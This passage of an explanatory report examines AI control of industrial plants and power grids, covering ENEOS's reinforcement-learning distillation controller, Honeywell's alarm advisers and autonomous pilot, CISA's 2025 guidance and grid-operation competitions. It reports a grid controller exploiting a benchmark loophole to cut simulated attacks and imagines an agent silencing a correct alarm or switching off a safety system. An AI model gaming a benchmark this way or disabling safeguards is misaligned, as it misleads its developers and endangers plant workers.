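The program then needs 4 × 5 = 20 probabilities in each state instead of 625, and a fifth valve adds only five more. However, each valve's probabilities depend on the sensor readings but not on the settings chosen for the other valves. If the plant needs exactly one more valve open, a program that is still exploring will sometimes open two.

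The number of sensors causes a similar problem. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) addresses it with a faster approximation of the kernel calculations, again in a simulator. Splitting the policy would save much less on the Yokkaichi column, which has only two valves. With five settings per valve, the split policy would need 10 probabilities instead of 25.

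### From the simulator to the plant

Yokogawa has let FKDPP learn directly on real equipment, but only where mistakes would do little harm. Kanokogi describes how the program took over the air conditioning at Yokogawa's own semiconductor plant in Komagane, where the team let it experiment for about 20 rounds on a quiet day during a production outage. Such experiments would be too dangerous on a column full of flammable hydrocarbons, so ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa spent 18 months on the project, from August 2020 to February 2022, and gave the program control in stages.

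The engineers first had the program learn by trial and error in a simulator based on the plant's design and operating data. They then checked the result against a year of readings from the real plant, according to a 2021 casebook from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). They looked at whether the program's control was stable and how it responded to problems. As in the Trane trial, the engineers could learn little from the old data about settings that nobody had tried.

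The engineers also ran the program on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

For the next six months the program recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This let the team see how the real column responded to the program's choices while a person could still reject any of them. The share of recommendations that operators rejected would be a useful measure of how ready the program was, but neither company has published it.

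Finally, the program took direct control. According to *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), it runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the DCS through a standard interface. Fixed rules limit the program's output. The DCS alarms, the interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and the other safety systems stayed on. Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier".

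Limits outside the program are necessary because training makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says the program loses reward in training when it moves away from the desired outcome. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), which is unconnected with the project, calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

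Operators can stop the program at any time and return to normal DCS operation. But the DCS could never control these two valves automatically, so the fallback is a person adjusting them by hand about every 15 minutes. Losing manual skill is therefore a more serious concern here than at Google, where a rule-based controller takes over. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that operators no longer had to do anything once the program was running. Staff still monitor the column from the control room, as Kanokogi notes in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), but operators who joined in the last four years may never have run it by hand. Neither company has said whether operators practise manual control.

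Under the old routine, the column could run for about 15 minutes between adjustments, which suggests that operators usually have minutes rather than seconds to react. A badly wrong valve setting could leave them less time. The companies have not published the process safety time for such a fault.

### What happened when the program took control

The program controlled the valves continuously for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said that nobody took over manually and that the column produced no butadiene that failed its quality standard. Yokogawa was slightly more guarded in its announcement at the time, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required".

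One member of the plant's staff recalled several calls that month from operators asking if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could have stopped it themselves, but they phoned a colleague first, and in a fast-moving fault such a call would use up some of the time available. The record of no takeovers also partly reflects what colleagues told them on those calls.

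If failures occur at random, a run of 840 hours without one shows with 95 percent confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 280 hours, or 12 days. The test also took place entirely in winter.

The longer run is more convincing. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control remained stable and no product was off-specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the program in March 2023. By Sakura's 2026 talk, it had been in use for more than four years with no problems related to the model. Four years of continuous operation without a failure would put the failure rate below about one every 16 months, by the same calculation as before.

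The accounts disagree about whether the same model was used throughout. The 2023 announcement says that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues say it needed no retraining. But Yokogawa's later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The accounts may describe different shutdowns, but if they describe the same one, the claim that the same model kept working after the plant was modified is wrong.

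The program keeps the liquid within 5 percent of its target level, and the staff would like to narrow that to 2 percent. They are building a new model and say they can return to the current one if the new one does not work.

### The 40 percent saving

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the program cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the baseline is narrower and covers only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. Donepudi and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, apply the figure to the column's total steam consumption.

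The difference could be large. If the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, including 4 to maintain the level, a 40 percent cut would save 1.6 tonnes an hour under the footnote's definition and 4 tonnes under the broader one. Neither company has published the tonnage. The emissions figure follows from the steam figure, so it is not independent evidence.

Like Google's 30 percent, the figure is a comparison with past performance, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Manual control may also have been easy to improve on. At Komagane, where engineers had already spent years improving the air conditioning, FKDPP cut gas use by only 3.6 percent. The two processes are very different, but a plant whose conventional controls already work well will probably get a result closer to Komagane's. Sakura similarly advises leaving PID and APC in place where they work.

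### How much outsiders have checked

Nearly all the evidence comes from Yokogawa, which sells the program, and ENEOS Materials, which uses it. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk, and Gopalakrishnan says that the customer calculated and approved the 40 percent figure. Still, ENEOS Materials has to sell the butadiene or turn it into rubber, so it would have little reason to keep using the program for four years if the program spoiled the product.

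Japanese officials have followed the project but have not independently tested the column. The FDMA casebook describes the design as it stood when the program was still only giving advice. METI, the economy ministry, subsidised the trial and later included it in a casebook based on interviews with the companies.

Tanoguchi says Yokogawa also checked the model against the government's guideline on AI reliability in plants. FDMA's summary of that guideline covers an external mechanism to correct the AI's output, an independent safety system and human involvement in decisions. These requirements are sensible, but a Yokogawa manager and an ENEOS Materials manager who led the project had both served on the committee that wrote the guideline. Tanoguchi also says the industry needs third-party guidelines.

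The algorithm won a Vaaler Award in 2025. According to Yokogawa (2025), an independent panel of experienced engineers chose the winners. The panel compared entries on novelty and usefulness and did not test the plant.

The companies have not said how many takeovers there have been since 2022, whether there were any near misses, or how often the fixed limits overrode the program. They have also not shown how the program behaves outside its training conditions, where its estimates are weakest. Another system in the FDMA casebook, from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, must warn operators when plant conditions fall outside the range of its training data. The entry for the Yokkaichi column lists no such warning, so its operators may have to recognise unfamiliar conditions from the column's behaviour or wait for an alarm.

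## Refinery control rooms, alarm advice and limits on language models

In a refinery, a single failure can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and the operator has to find the one that matters. Honeywell sells refineries software that advises operators on how to respond, and at a plastics plant in Abu Dhabi it has tested software that responds without them.

### Alarm floods

*Lead Process Safety Metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At the threshold, an operator has about a minute to read each alarm, work out the cause and act.

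IChemE draws partly on EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the latest revision of a guide first published in 1999. ABB, a supplier of control systems, lists some of the guide's targets. An operator should get fewer than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Only about 5 percent of alarms should have high priority.

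Many control rooms have missed these targets even on quiet days. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the target for normal operation, about a quarter had one or two alarms every ten minutes, and the remaining 40 percent or so had more. The figures are more than twenty years old, and consoles may have improved since.

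The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm that morning disturbed several units. In one of them, the outlet valve of a vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel and overflowed through the relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is 25 times the rate that counts as a flood.

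Besides the alarm problems, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists poor maintenance, displays that gave no overview of the process, and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Software that ranked the alarms might have helped the operators find the important ones, but if it had relied on the valve's reported position, it would have used the same false information they did. Comparing the flows into and out of the vessel would have been more useful.

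### Alarm guidance at El Segundo

At Chevron's refinery in El Segundo, California, software displays recommended actions on the operator's console when a reading reaches a critical alarm limit, according to Honeywell executive Rahul Negi in ManufacturingTomorrow's *Why 2026 Will Redefine Manufacturing Autonomy*. The operator decides whether to carry them out.

The recommendations come from what operators did in the past. When Honeywell and Chevron announced their collaboration, Honeywell (2024) said the software would search old records for alarm patterns and for the actions that had returned the process to normal. Chevron has five to ten years of such records. In Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* (2025), Chevron engineer Amit Jain explains how the company used them, though he does not name the refinery.

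Chevron first tried machine learning alone and got what Jain calls "a lot of hallucinations". The software could not identify which actions were responses to which alarms, because several things are always happening in a refinery at once. Suppose operators opened a drain on a storage tank soon after 30 of the last 50 high-temperature alarms on a furnace, only because both tend to happen at the start of a shift. From the records alone, opening the drain would appear to cool the furnace.

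Chevron and Honeywell therefore built a knowledge graph, a map of how the refinery's equipment, controls and safety procedures connect. It also shows which alarms could trigger a shutdown of which processes. In the example, the map would show no connection between the tank and the furnace, so the software could rule out the drain as a response. Jain says building the map was one of the biggest challenges.

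A person then checks each recommended response, and only approved ones reach the console. Because the check happens in advance, the reviewer has time to consult drawings and colleagues, unlike an operator in the middle of an upset. However, the reviewer approves a response to a type of alarm and cannot know which instruments will be faulty when it sounds, so the operator still has to judge whether the advice fits.

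The method works best for alarms that have happened often. Jain says operators generally respond quickly to alarms they have seen before and need time to analyse the others. Pooled records help a new operator with an alarm that experienced colleagues have handled many times. They help much less with an alarm nobody at the refinery has handled, and disasters usually involve at least one such alarm.

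The advice also does not reduce the number of alarms. At the rate reached in Milford Haven, nobody could read a separate recommendation for each alarm, so the software would need to group them or choose which ones to address. Negi says the advice reduces alarm fatigue, but he gives no figures. Neither he nor Jain explains what the software shows during an alarm flood or how often operators follow its recommendations.

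### Warnings before the alarm

Software can also warn operators before an alarm sounds. TotalEnergies tried this at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down the heaviest part of the oil. According to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, Honeywell's software predicted five dips in steam pressure an average of 12 minutes ahead, within the target of 10 to 15 minutes. Operators used the time to shed noncritical demand.

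A later account, Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, gives a warning time of 10 to 18 minutes and describes the software as useful "with a few caveats and added tasks". Honeywell (2026) reported an average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes across its pilots when it launched the product commercially in March.

Suppose a fault causes harm 8 minutes after the alarm, and an operator needs just over 5 minutes to respond. The response would fail Bridges's test because it takes more than half the process safety time. If a warning came 5 minutes before the alarm, the operator would have 13 minutes and the response would pass. But a plant could count on those extra minutes only if the warning came every time, and an average warning time does not show the shortest warning or how many dips the software missed.

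The five successes at Port Arthur are encouraging but hard to interpret without the number of false warnings. If the software checked for a coming dip every ten minutes for 90 days, it would make 12,960 checks. If only 1 percent of those produced a false warning, operators would get about 130 false warnings along with the five real ones, and would soon learn to ignore them all.

### The Borouge pilot

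Borouge, a plastics maker, went further at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Negi says Honeywell piloted a "fully autonomous control room" there that could handle specific failure scenarios on a furnace and a gas redistillation unit without human intervention. The software stayed within defined safety parameters. The pilot was much narrower than the phrase suggests, because the companies chose the failures and the equipment beforehand.

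In their announcements, the companies call the work a proof of concept. Borouge says that it took place in a live production environment after trials in 2025, and that the next steps are to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. Honeywell (2026) repeated this in June, when it introduced the product, Experion Cognition, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. In the same announcement, Honeywell's Jim Masso said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", although that had not yet happened at Borouge.

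The announcement also quotes a Borouge executive who calls the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. Whether it was first depends on the definition, because ENEOS Materials gave software direct control of a distillation column in 2022. The ENEOS software at Yokkaichi makes small adjustments all day, while the Borouge software at Ruwais had to respond when something went wrong.

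| Site | What the software does | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron, El Segundo | Recommends a response to a critical alarm | Operator | In use |
| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur | Predicts dips in steam pressure | Operator | Pilot of a product now on sale |
| Borouge, Ruwais | Handles chosen failures on a furnace and a gas unit | Software | Completed proof of concept |

Borouge says the results indicate the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, cut downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. These are projections, and a short trial could hardly measure the effect on downtime because unplanned shutdowns are rare. If a unit has five a year, the number will typically vary by about two in either direction by chance, so confirming a reduction of one a year would take many years.

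The pilot would be easier to judge if the announcements included the number of failure scenarios, whether the failures happened naturally or were staged by engineers, and how often an operator took over. A program that handled 50 natural failures without help would be much more impressive than one that handled three staged ones.

### One faulty thermometer

A hypothetical furnace, with invented figures, shows how the adviser, the autonomous controller and the safety instrumented system would respond to the same fault. The furnace heats oil to 370 °C. Thermometer A feeds the controller that sets the fuel flow, and thermometer B triggers an alarm at 390 °C. The safety instrumented system has three thermometers of its own and cuts off the fuel when two of them reach 420 °C. The tubes that carry the oil may burst at 450 °C.

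One day thermometer A sticks at 365 °C. The conventional controller adds fuel to make up the missing five degrees, and keeps adding more because A's reading never changes. The true temperature rises by 5 °C a minute. The alarm will sound after 4 minutes, the safety system will act after 10, and the tubes will be in danger after 16.

An adviser does nothing until the alarm sounds. A good recommendation would then be to reduce the fuel by hand and compare the two thermometers. But suppose that in most of the old records with B high and A normal, the fault was in B. The software might then recommend sending a technician to check B and leaving the fuel alone. The operator has six minutes to notice that this is wrong. The screen shows that the fuel flow has been climbing for four minutes while the oil flow has stayed the same, so the oil must be getting hotter, whatever A shows. If the operator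 follows the advice anyway, the safety system shuts the furnace down, and the refinery loses production but the tubes are not damaged.

An autonomous controller could do better than either the adviser or the conventional controller. If it calculates the expected temperature from the fuel and oil flows, it can detect the fault in A within a minute or two, switch to B and reduce the fuel before any alarm sounds. In BizTech, Ford, the Honeywell executive, lists handling sensor malfunctions among the promising early uses of agents.

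But if it handles the fault badly, a person is less likely to notice. Suppose it treats B as the faulty thermometer and silences B's alarm. It then adds fuel until it reaches a fixed limit on the fuel flow, which happens to hold the furnace at 410 °C. The limit has prevented an accident, but the furnace is now 40 °C too hot, and nothing prompts the operator or the safety system to act. Switching back to the conventional controller would not help, because it also reads thermometer A.

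The safety instrumented system does not need to know which of A and B is right. It uses neither, and it requires two of its own three thermometers to agree, so a single faulty one cannot block a shutdown or cause one. If each has a probability *p* of having failed without anyone noticing, the probability that at least two have failed is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 1 percent, this is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single thermometer. The formula assumes the thermometers fail independently. If 5 percent of the failures affect all three at once, for example because a technician calibrated them all wrongly on the same day, the probability rises to about 8 in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth thermometer would help less than having a different technician calibrate each one.

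The safety system catches only errors that drive the temperature past its limit.

| Wrong step | Operator | Safety instrumented system |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fuel rising after the alarm | Has 6 minutes to notice | Cuts off the fuel at 420 °C |
| Hold the furnace at 410 °C for weeks | Notices only by checking B or the fuel use | Does not act |
| Cut the fuel because A reads falsely high | Probably notices when product quality falls | Does not act |
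| Switch off the safety system as a nuisance | Has to refuse | Cannot act |

The errors in the second and third rows cost money and wear out equipment. The error in the last row is the most dangerous because it removes the safety system that makes the other errors tolerable. A plant can reduce that risk by giving neither the agent nor the operator alone the authority to switch the system off.

### The December 2025 guidance

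On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It applies to refineries, water works and power grids. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

In the second principle, CISA tells owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before adopting a more complex one. In the furnace example, a simple rule that raises an alarm when thermometers A and B differ by more than 10 °C would detect the fault after about one minute, once the true temperature passed 375 °C. It would not show which thermometer was wrong, but it would give the operator nine minutes before the shutdown instead of six. An owner should be able to explain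 what an agent would add to this rule.

The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are unreliable and can produce plausible but false answers or invented data. The warning refers to "AI such as LLMs", so it may also cover other kinds of AI that are equally unreliable. Safety here means only preventing physical harm and does not include cybersecurity.

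What counts as making a safety decision is less clear. An operator who follows a language model's advice during an alarm has formally made the decision, but the agencies also worry about false information reaching the people who decide, and that concern applies equally to advice. The sensible reading is that a language model may help an operator understand a situation, but nothing needed to prevent an accident should depend on its answer being right.

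The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems need more caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies want mandatory human intervention to be triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from an alternative sensor. A person can take that reading. In the example, a technician could use a handheld infrared thermometer to determine whether A or B is wrong.

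CISA also wants owners to know how often a system misses faults and how often it raises false warnings, and to compare the number of false warnings with the number of real events. The published results from Port Arthur lack this comparison. The agencies note that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error, so a program meant to reduce a flood of alarms can make it worse.

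Adding AI to a plant creates new ways for the plant to fail. CISA wants owners to have a fallback controller and to cover these failures in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Owners should test an AI system away from production first, then on more realistic equipment. They should record its inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell its actions from an operator's. Suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and owners should control whether AI features are on.

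Some of the advice is harder to apply to an AI that controls equipment than to one that only advises. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in, because an attacker could use that connection. An advisory system can work this way, since a person carries out its recommendations. An autonomous controller needs a connection to the valves, so its owner has to protect that connection or run the software inside the plant's own network. The agencies also mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads. An assistant that reads shift logs could pick up hidden instructions from an entry.

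The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that current international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computing. They also leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. An owner who follows every recommendation would have a much better-run system but still no accepted way to certify it.

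### The case for more autonomy

Honeywell's case starts with the same problem as the alarm guidelines. According to a company presentation reported by Control Global, operators have learned to run plants well in steady conditions but are flooded with alarms and data when conditions change. Milford Haven supports this argument. Two people facing an alarm every 2.4 seconds could not have provided useful oversight. A program that shut off the right flow in the first few minutes would have helped them more than any advice.

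Honeywell also argues that, as experienced operators retire, delegating the analysis to agents lets less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Negi writes in ManufacturingTomorrow that up to 90 percent of operational errors in many process plants stem from human variability due to skill gaps. He gives no source for the figure, and Honeywell has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the proposed solution. But refineries do lose knowledge when people retire, and Jain describes the same problem from the customer's side.

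In BizTech, Honeywell's Ford says people should stay involved in safety-critical decisions, emergencies and new situations that the historical data may not cover. He recommends agents for repetitive work with well-defined procedures, such as routine start-ups and shutdowns, and wants companies to test them on simulators before giving them any authority. The Borouge pilot fits his description of suitable work if the chosen failures had well-understood remedies, but less well if a furnace failure counts as safety-critical. Ford does not say who would decide that.

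Ford accepts that an agent may use generative AI to analyse a situation, provided that fixed rules constrain any action it takes. These rules might include equipment limits and approved procedures. They would stop an agent from setting a furnace to 500 °C, but might not stop it from choosing the wrong thermometer and holding the furnace at 410 °C, because each step could be within the limits.

The 2026 evidence from Honeywell's own products is mostly about advice. Honeywell says the assistant it launched in March uses language models to analyse a site's data in real time and warn operators of impending problems. The reported warnings of 5 to 10 minutes show that this kind of assistant can be useful, but not how often its explanations or recommendations were wrong. Honeywell describes the Borouge pilot in terms of AI models and agents but does not say whether a language model chose any of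 the actions, so the pilot cannot show whether language models are reliable enough to control a process.

The staffing argument also has a weakness that Bainbridge identified in 1983. If agents handle the familiar faults, operators are left with the unfamiliar ones, which take the most experience to handle. Operators hired with less experience because they have the software would be poorly prepared for those faults.

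Honeywell also expects its software to increase each operator's scope of responsibilities. Whether that is safe depends on how many units can need help at once. Suppose one operator oversees four units instead of two, and a power dip disturbs all four. If the agents can handle three, the operator can concentrate on the fourth. But if the dip creates conditions the agents can't handle, one operator may have to help all four units within the same few minutes, a job previously split between two people.

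## Power grids, simulated operators and real control rooms

A refinery's safety system can shut the process down and leave it safe, but a power grid has no equivalent because a shutdown is the accident operators are trying to prevent. When a line is overloaded, automatic protection disconnects it to prevent damage. Its power then moves to other lines, which may also overload. Operators try to stop this sequence before it causes a blackout. A blackout can strand machines far from the control room, as happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco.

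### When a line trips

Electricity divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot simply send it down the emptiest one. In an invented example, three parallel lines carry 450 megawatts (MW) into a city.

| Line | Limit | Flow before | Flow after A trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | 225 MW | 0 MW |
| B | 400 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW |
| C | 120 MW | 75 MW | 150 MW |

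The new flow on each remaining line is

new flow = old flow + L × flow that A carried

Engineers call L the line outage distribution factor and can calculate it in advance from the layout of the network. Here L is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, so C carries 75 + 1/3 × 225 = 150 MW, a quarter more than its limit. The formula ignores losses and changes in voltage. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use the formula to pick promising switching actions, then check those in a fuller simulation.

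A line can usually carry more than its limit for a short time before its protection disconnects it. If C disconnects after 15 minutes, B has to carry all 450 MW, which is 50 MW over its limit. If B disconnects 15 minutes later, the city loses power half an hour after the first failure.

Since C takes a third of the power on the two remaining lines, the operator has to reduce the total on those lines from 450 to 360 MW. The cheapest way is to reroute power by switching equipment at a substation, for example so that another part of the grid supplies 90 MW of the city's demand. If no such route exists, the operator can pay a power station in the city to produce more and one outside to produce less, which engineers call redispatch. As a last resort, the operator can cut off customers.

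Suppose there is no other route, and the city's power station can add 5 MW a minute. If the operator calls on it immediately, it adds 75 MW in 15 minutes, and the operator has to cut off 15 MW of demand. If the operator takes five minutes to decide, the station adds only 50 MW in time, and the operator has to cut off 40 MW.

Grid operators normally try to avoid this situation by running the grid so that it can lose any one line without overloading the rest. In the example, they would have limited imports to 360 MW beforehand and used the local power station for the other 90 MW, even if its electricity cost more. Unexpected weather or a second failure can still leave them with an overload to fix in real time. According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from a software company that builds such agents, rerouting power costs almost nothing,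 but the right switching action can be hard to find because there are so many possibilities.

### The power network competitions

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to find out whether software could operate a grid. Competitors submit an agent that runs a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, in which the agent had to keep the grid running for a week in five-minute steps, or 2,016 steps in all.

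At each step the agent sees the flow on every line and the supply and demand at every substation. It can switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change the output of power stations. Switching alone gives it more than 70,000 possible actions. The rules restrict how many actions it can take at once and how soon it can act on the same equipment again. It may simulate an action before taking it, as a human operator would. In one of the two tracks, an "opponent" program disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent fails as soon as any customer loses power.

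The organisers scored each week −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting only as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for finishing the week. An agent could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but no team earned any.

More than 300 people took part. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59.26 in the track with an opponent and 51.06 in the track where the share of renewable energy varied. Nine of the 24 weeks with an opponent went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when higher demand puts more load on the grid. The results were strong for the time, but no utility could accept an agent that failed that often.

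The competition also gave mixed evidence on whether the agents needed machine learning. Four of the top five teams in each track used reinforcement learning. But in the track with varying renewables, a simple program that simulated 200 well-chosen actions came second, less than two points behind Baidu. All of the top ten agents in both tracks simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams did not fully trust what their agents had learned.

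Performance has since improved much, especially on small networks. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by searching many moves ahead. Their agent kept the grid running for an average of 98.43 percent of a four-week run, compared with 10.5 percent for an agent that did nothing. It did best when it was rewarded only for that, rather than for a mixture of goals. However, the test network had only 14 substations and 405 possible switching actions, while real transmission networks have thousands of connection points.

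In a 2026 challenge, a controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 unseen weeks on a network of 118 substations. When the grid is under strain, the controller generates candidate actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It decides in less than 0.77 seconds in 99 percent of cases. It has no learned decision rule. The team had tried adding learned components, but none detectably improved it.

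The controller also exploits a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated opponent cancels its attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line switched off in each of the three regions. In 764 test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 706 runs with the trick and 679 without it, so most of its success does not depend on the trick.

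The trick would be harmful on a real grid, because a storm can bring down a line whether or not another is out of service, and switching lines off leaves the grid with less spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the trick themselves and disclosed it, but a learning agent could find a similar loophole on its own, and its developers might notice only that its score had gone up.

### A budget for the operator's attention

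The 2021 edition tested an ability that matters more in a control room, whether an agent can predict its own failures. The organisers expected people to remain in charge of grids for the foreseeable future, so they wanted an assistant that would call for help in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains how they scored this.

The agent can send an alarm that names one of three areas of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget otherwise grows by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but then has to wait 16 hours before it can send another.

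If the agent finishes the week, its alarm score is 100, whatever alarms it sent. If it fails after a timely alarm, the score is

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm counts as timely if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later alarm leaves an operator too little time to study the problem, while an earlier one is too vague to be useful. If the agent fails without a timely alarm, it scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

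Under this formula, an alarm raised 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area would score 100 × (1 − 10/25) × 0.67 = 40. The published results give 56 for such alarms, which fits a version of the formula that squares 10/25. Either way, an agent scores highest by warning about 35 minutes ahead.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a timely alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. In six of the seven failures without a timely alarm, the agent's best alarm came just 10 minutes before the blackout, often after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up sent its alarm 75 minutes ahead and then had too little budget left to send another.

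The agents therefore usually detected that they were in trouble, but often too late for a person to help. They were also poor at locating the trouble. The published scores imply that only one of the nine timely alarms identified the right area.

False alarms are harder to judge. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day and ran the grid for about 132 days, so it sent roughly 80 alarms for eight failures. Some of the alarms that were not followed by a failure may have been reasonable, if the agent was in real difficulty and then recovered. But the scoring does not distinguish these from needless alarms. The agent loses no points directly for an unnecessary alarm, and it gains nothing by staying silent when its alarm budget is full. A real operator might start to ignore an assistant that was usually wrong, even if it stayed within its budget.

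No person received the alarms, and they did not change what happened next in the simulation. The competition therefore measured whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a warned operator could prevent the blackout. An experienced operator might prevent it in 35 minutes, but one who had spent months watching the agent succeed might not, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

The organisers also tested a simple rule of their own that sends an alarm whenever one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule warned in time in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with a much more capable agent. They then improved the rule by simulating the loss of each line that the opponent might attack. This raised the number of scenarios with timely warnings to 21 for the passive agent, but only 13 for the capable one.

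The capable agent was harder to predict because it could fix many of the overloads that triggered the rule. Alarms for those overloads used up the budget, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. A fixed rule may therefore become less useful as the agent improves. Marot and colleagues suggest training the alarm as well, and conclude that the best agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

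The 2023 edition changed the task by requiring agents to raise an alert when they might be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour. Artelys won with 64.96 points, against 64.11 for the runner-up. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable energy, but Artelys scored 61.13 on alerts, compared with 48.97. The published scores imply that alerts counted for a quarter of the total, which was enough to decide the result.

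Artelys also tested its agent in a more realistic simulator not used in training. The agent's score, excluding alerts, fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining on a few scenarios. A real grid would probably differ from the training simulator more than this second simulator did. Artelys acknowledges that many problems remain before operators can use such agents, and says the most important is probably the design of the interface between operator and agent.

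### Language models that call the simulator

Researchers have recently turned to agents built on language models. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that forecast or optimise to agents that interpret requests in ordinary language, look up information about the grid and run other programs. In the usual design, a conventional simulator, rather than the language model, calculates physical quantities such as the load on a line.

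*Grid-Mind* (2026) applies this design to planning decisions about whether a new power station or large customer can connect to the grid. The agent extracts the location, capacity and type of equipment from the request, then runs up to five tools in a single turn. It must base each approval or rejection on violations that the simulation finds. This protects against invented results, but not against a misread request. If a developer asks to connect 150 MW and the agent enters 15 MW, the agent could approve the project based on accurate results for the wrong capacity.

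Planning is a sensible place to start because engineers have days or weeks to find such a mistake before anyone builds anything, while the control-room operator in the three-line example has 15 minutes. Duke Energy, an American utility, uses agents for planning in this way and leaves the decisions to its engineers.

Other agents have tried to control grids directly, but only in simulation. Schäfer and Kummerow, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, report that their agent consistently resolved overloads on simulated local grids by switching lines or adjusting transformers. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) is about supporting the decisions of control-room staff, which is much closer to what utilities are now trying.

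### An agent that can only read

GridCompanion, from Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, shows how cautious real control rooms still are. The institute's announcement, *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026), describes an agent that answers operators' questions by running conventional analysis programs. It can help explain a fault, check whether grid data are plausible or write up an incident. It runs on the utility's own computers, without an internet connection, and can only read data from the control systems. Only an operator can make changes to the grid.

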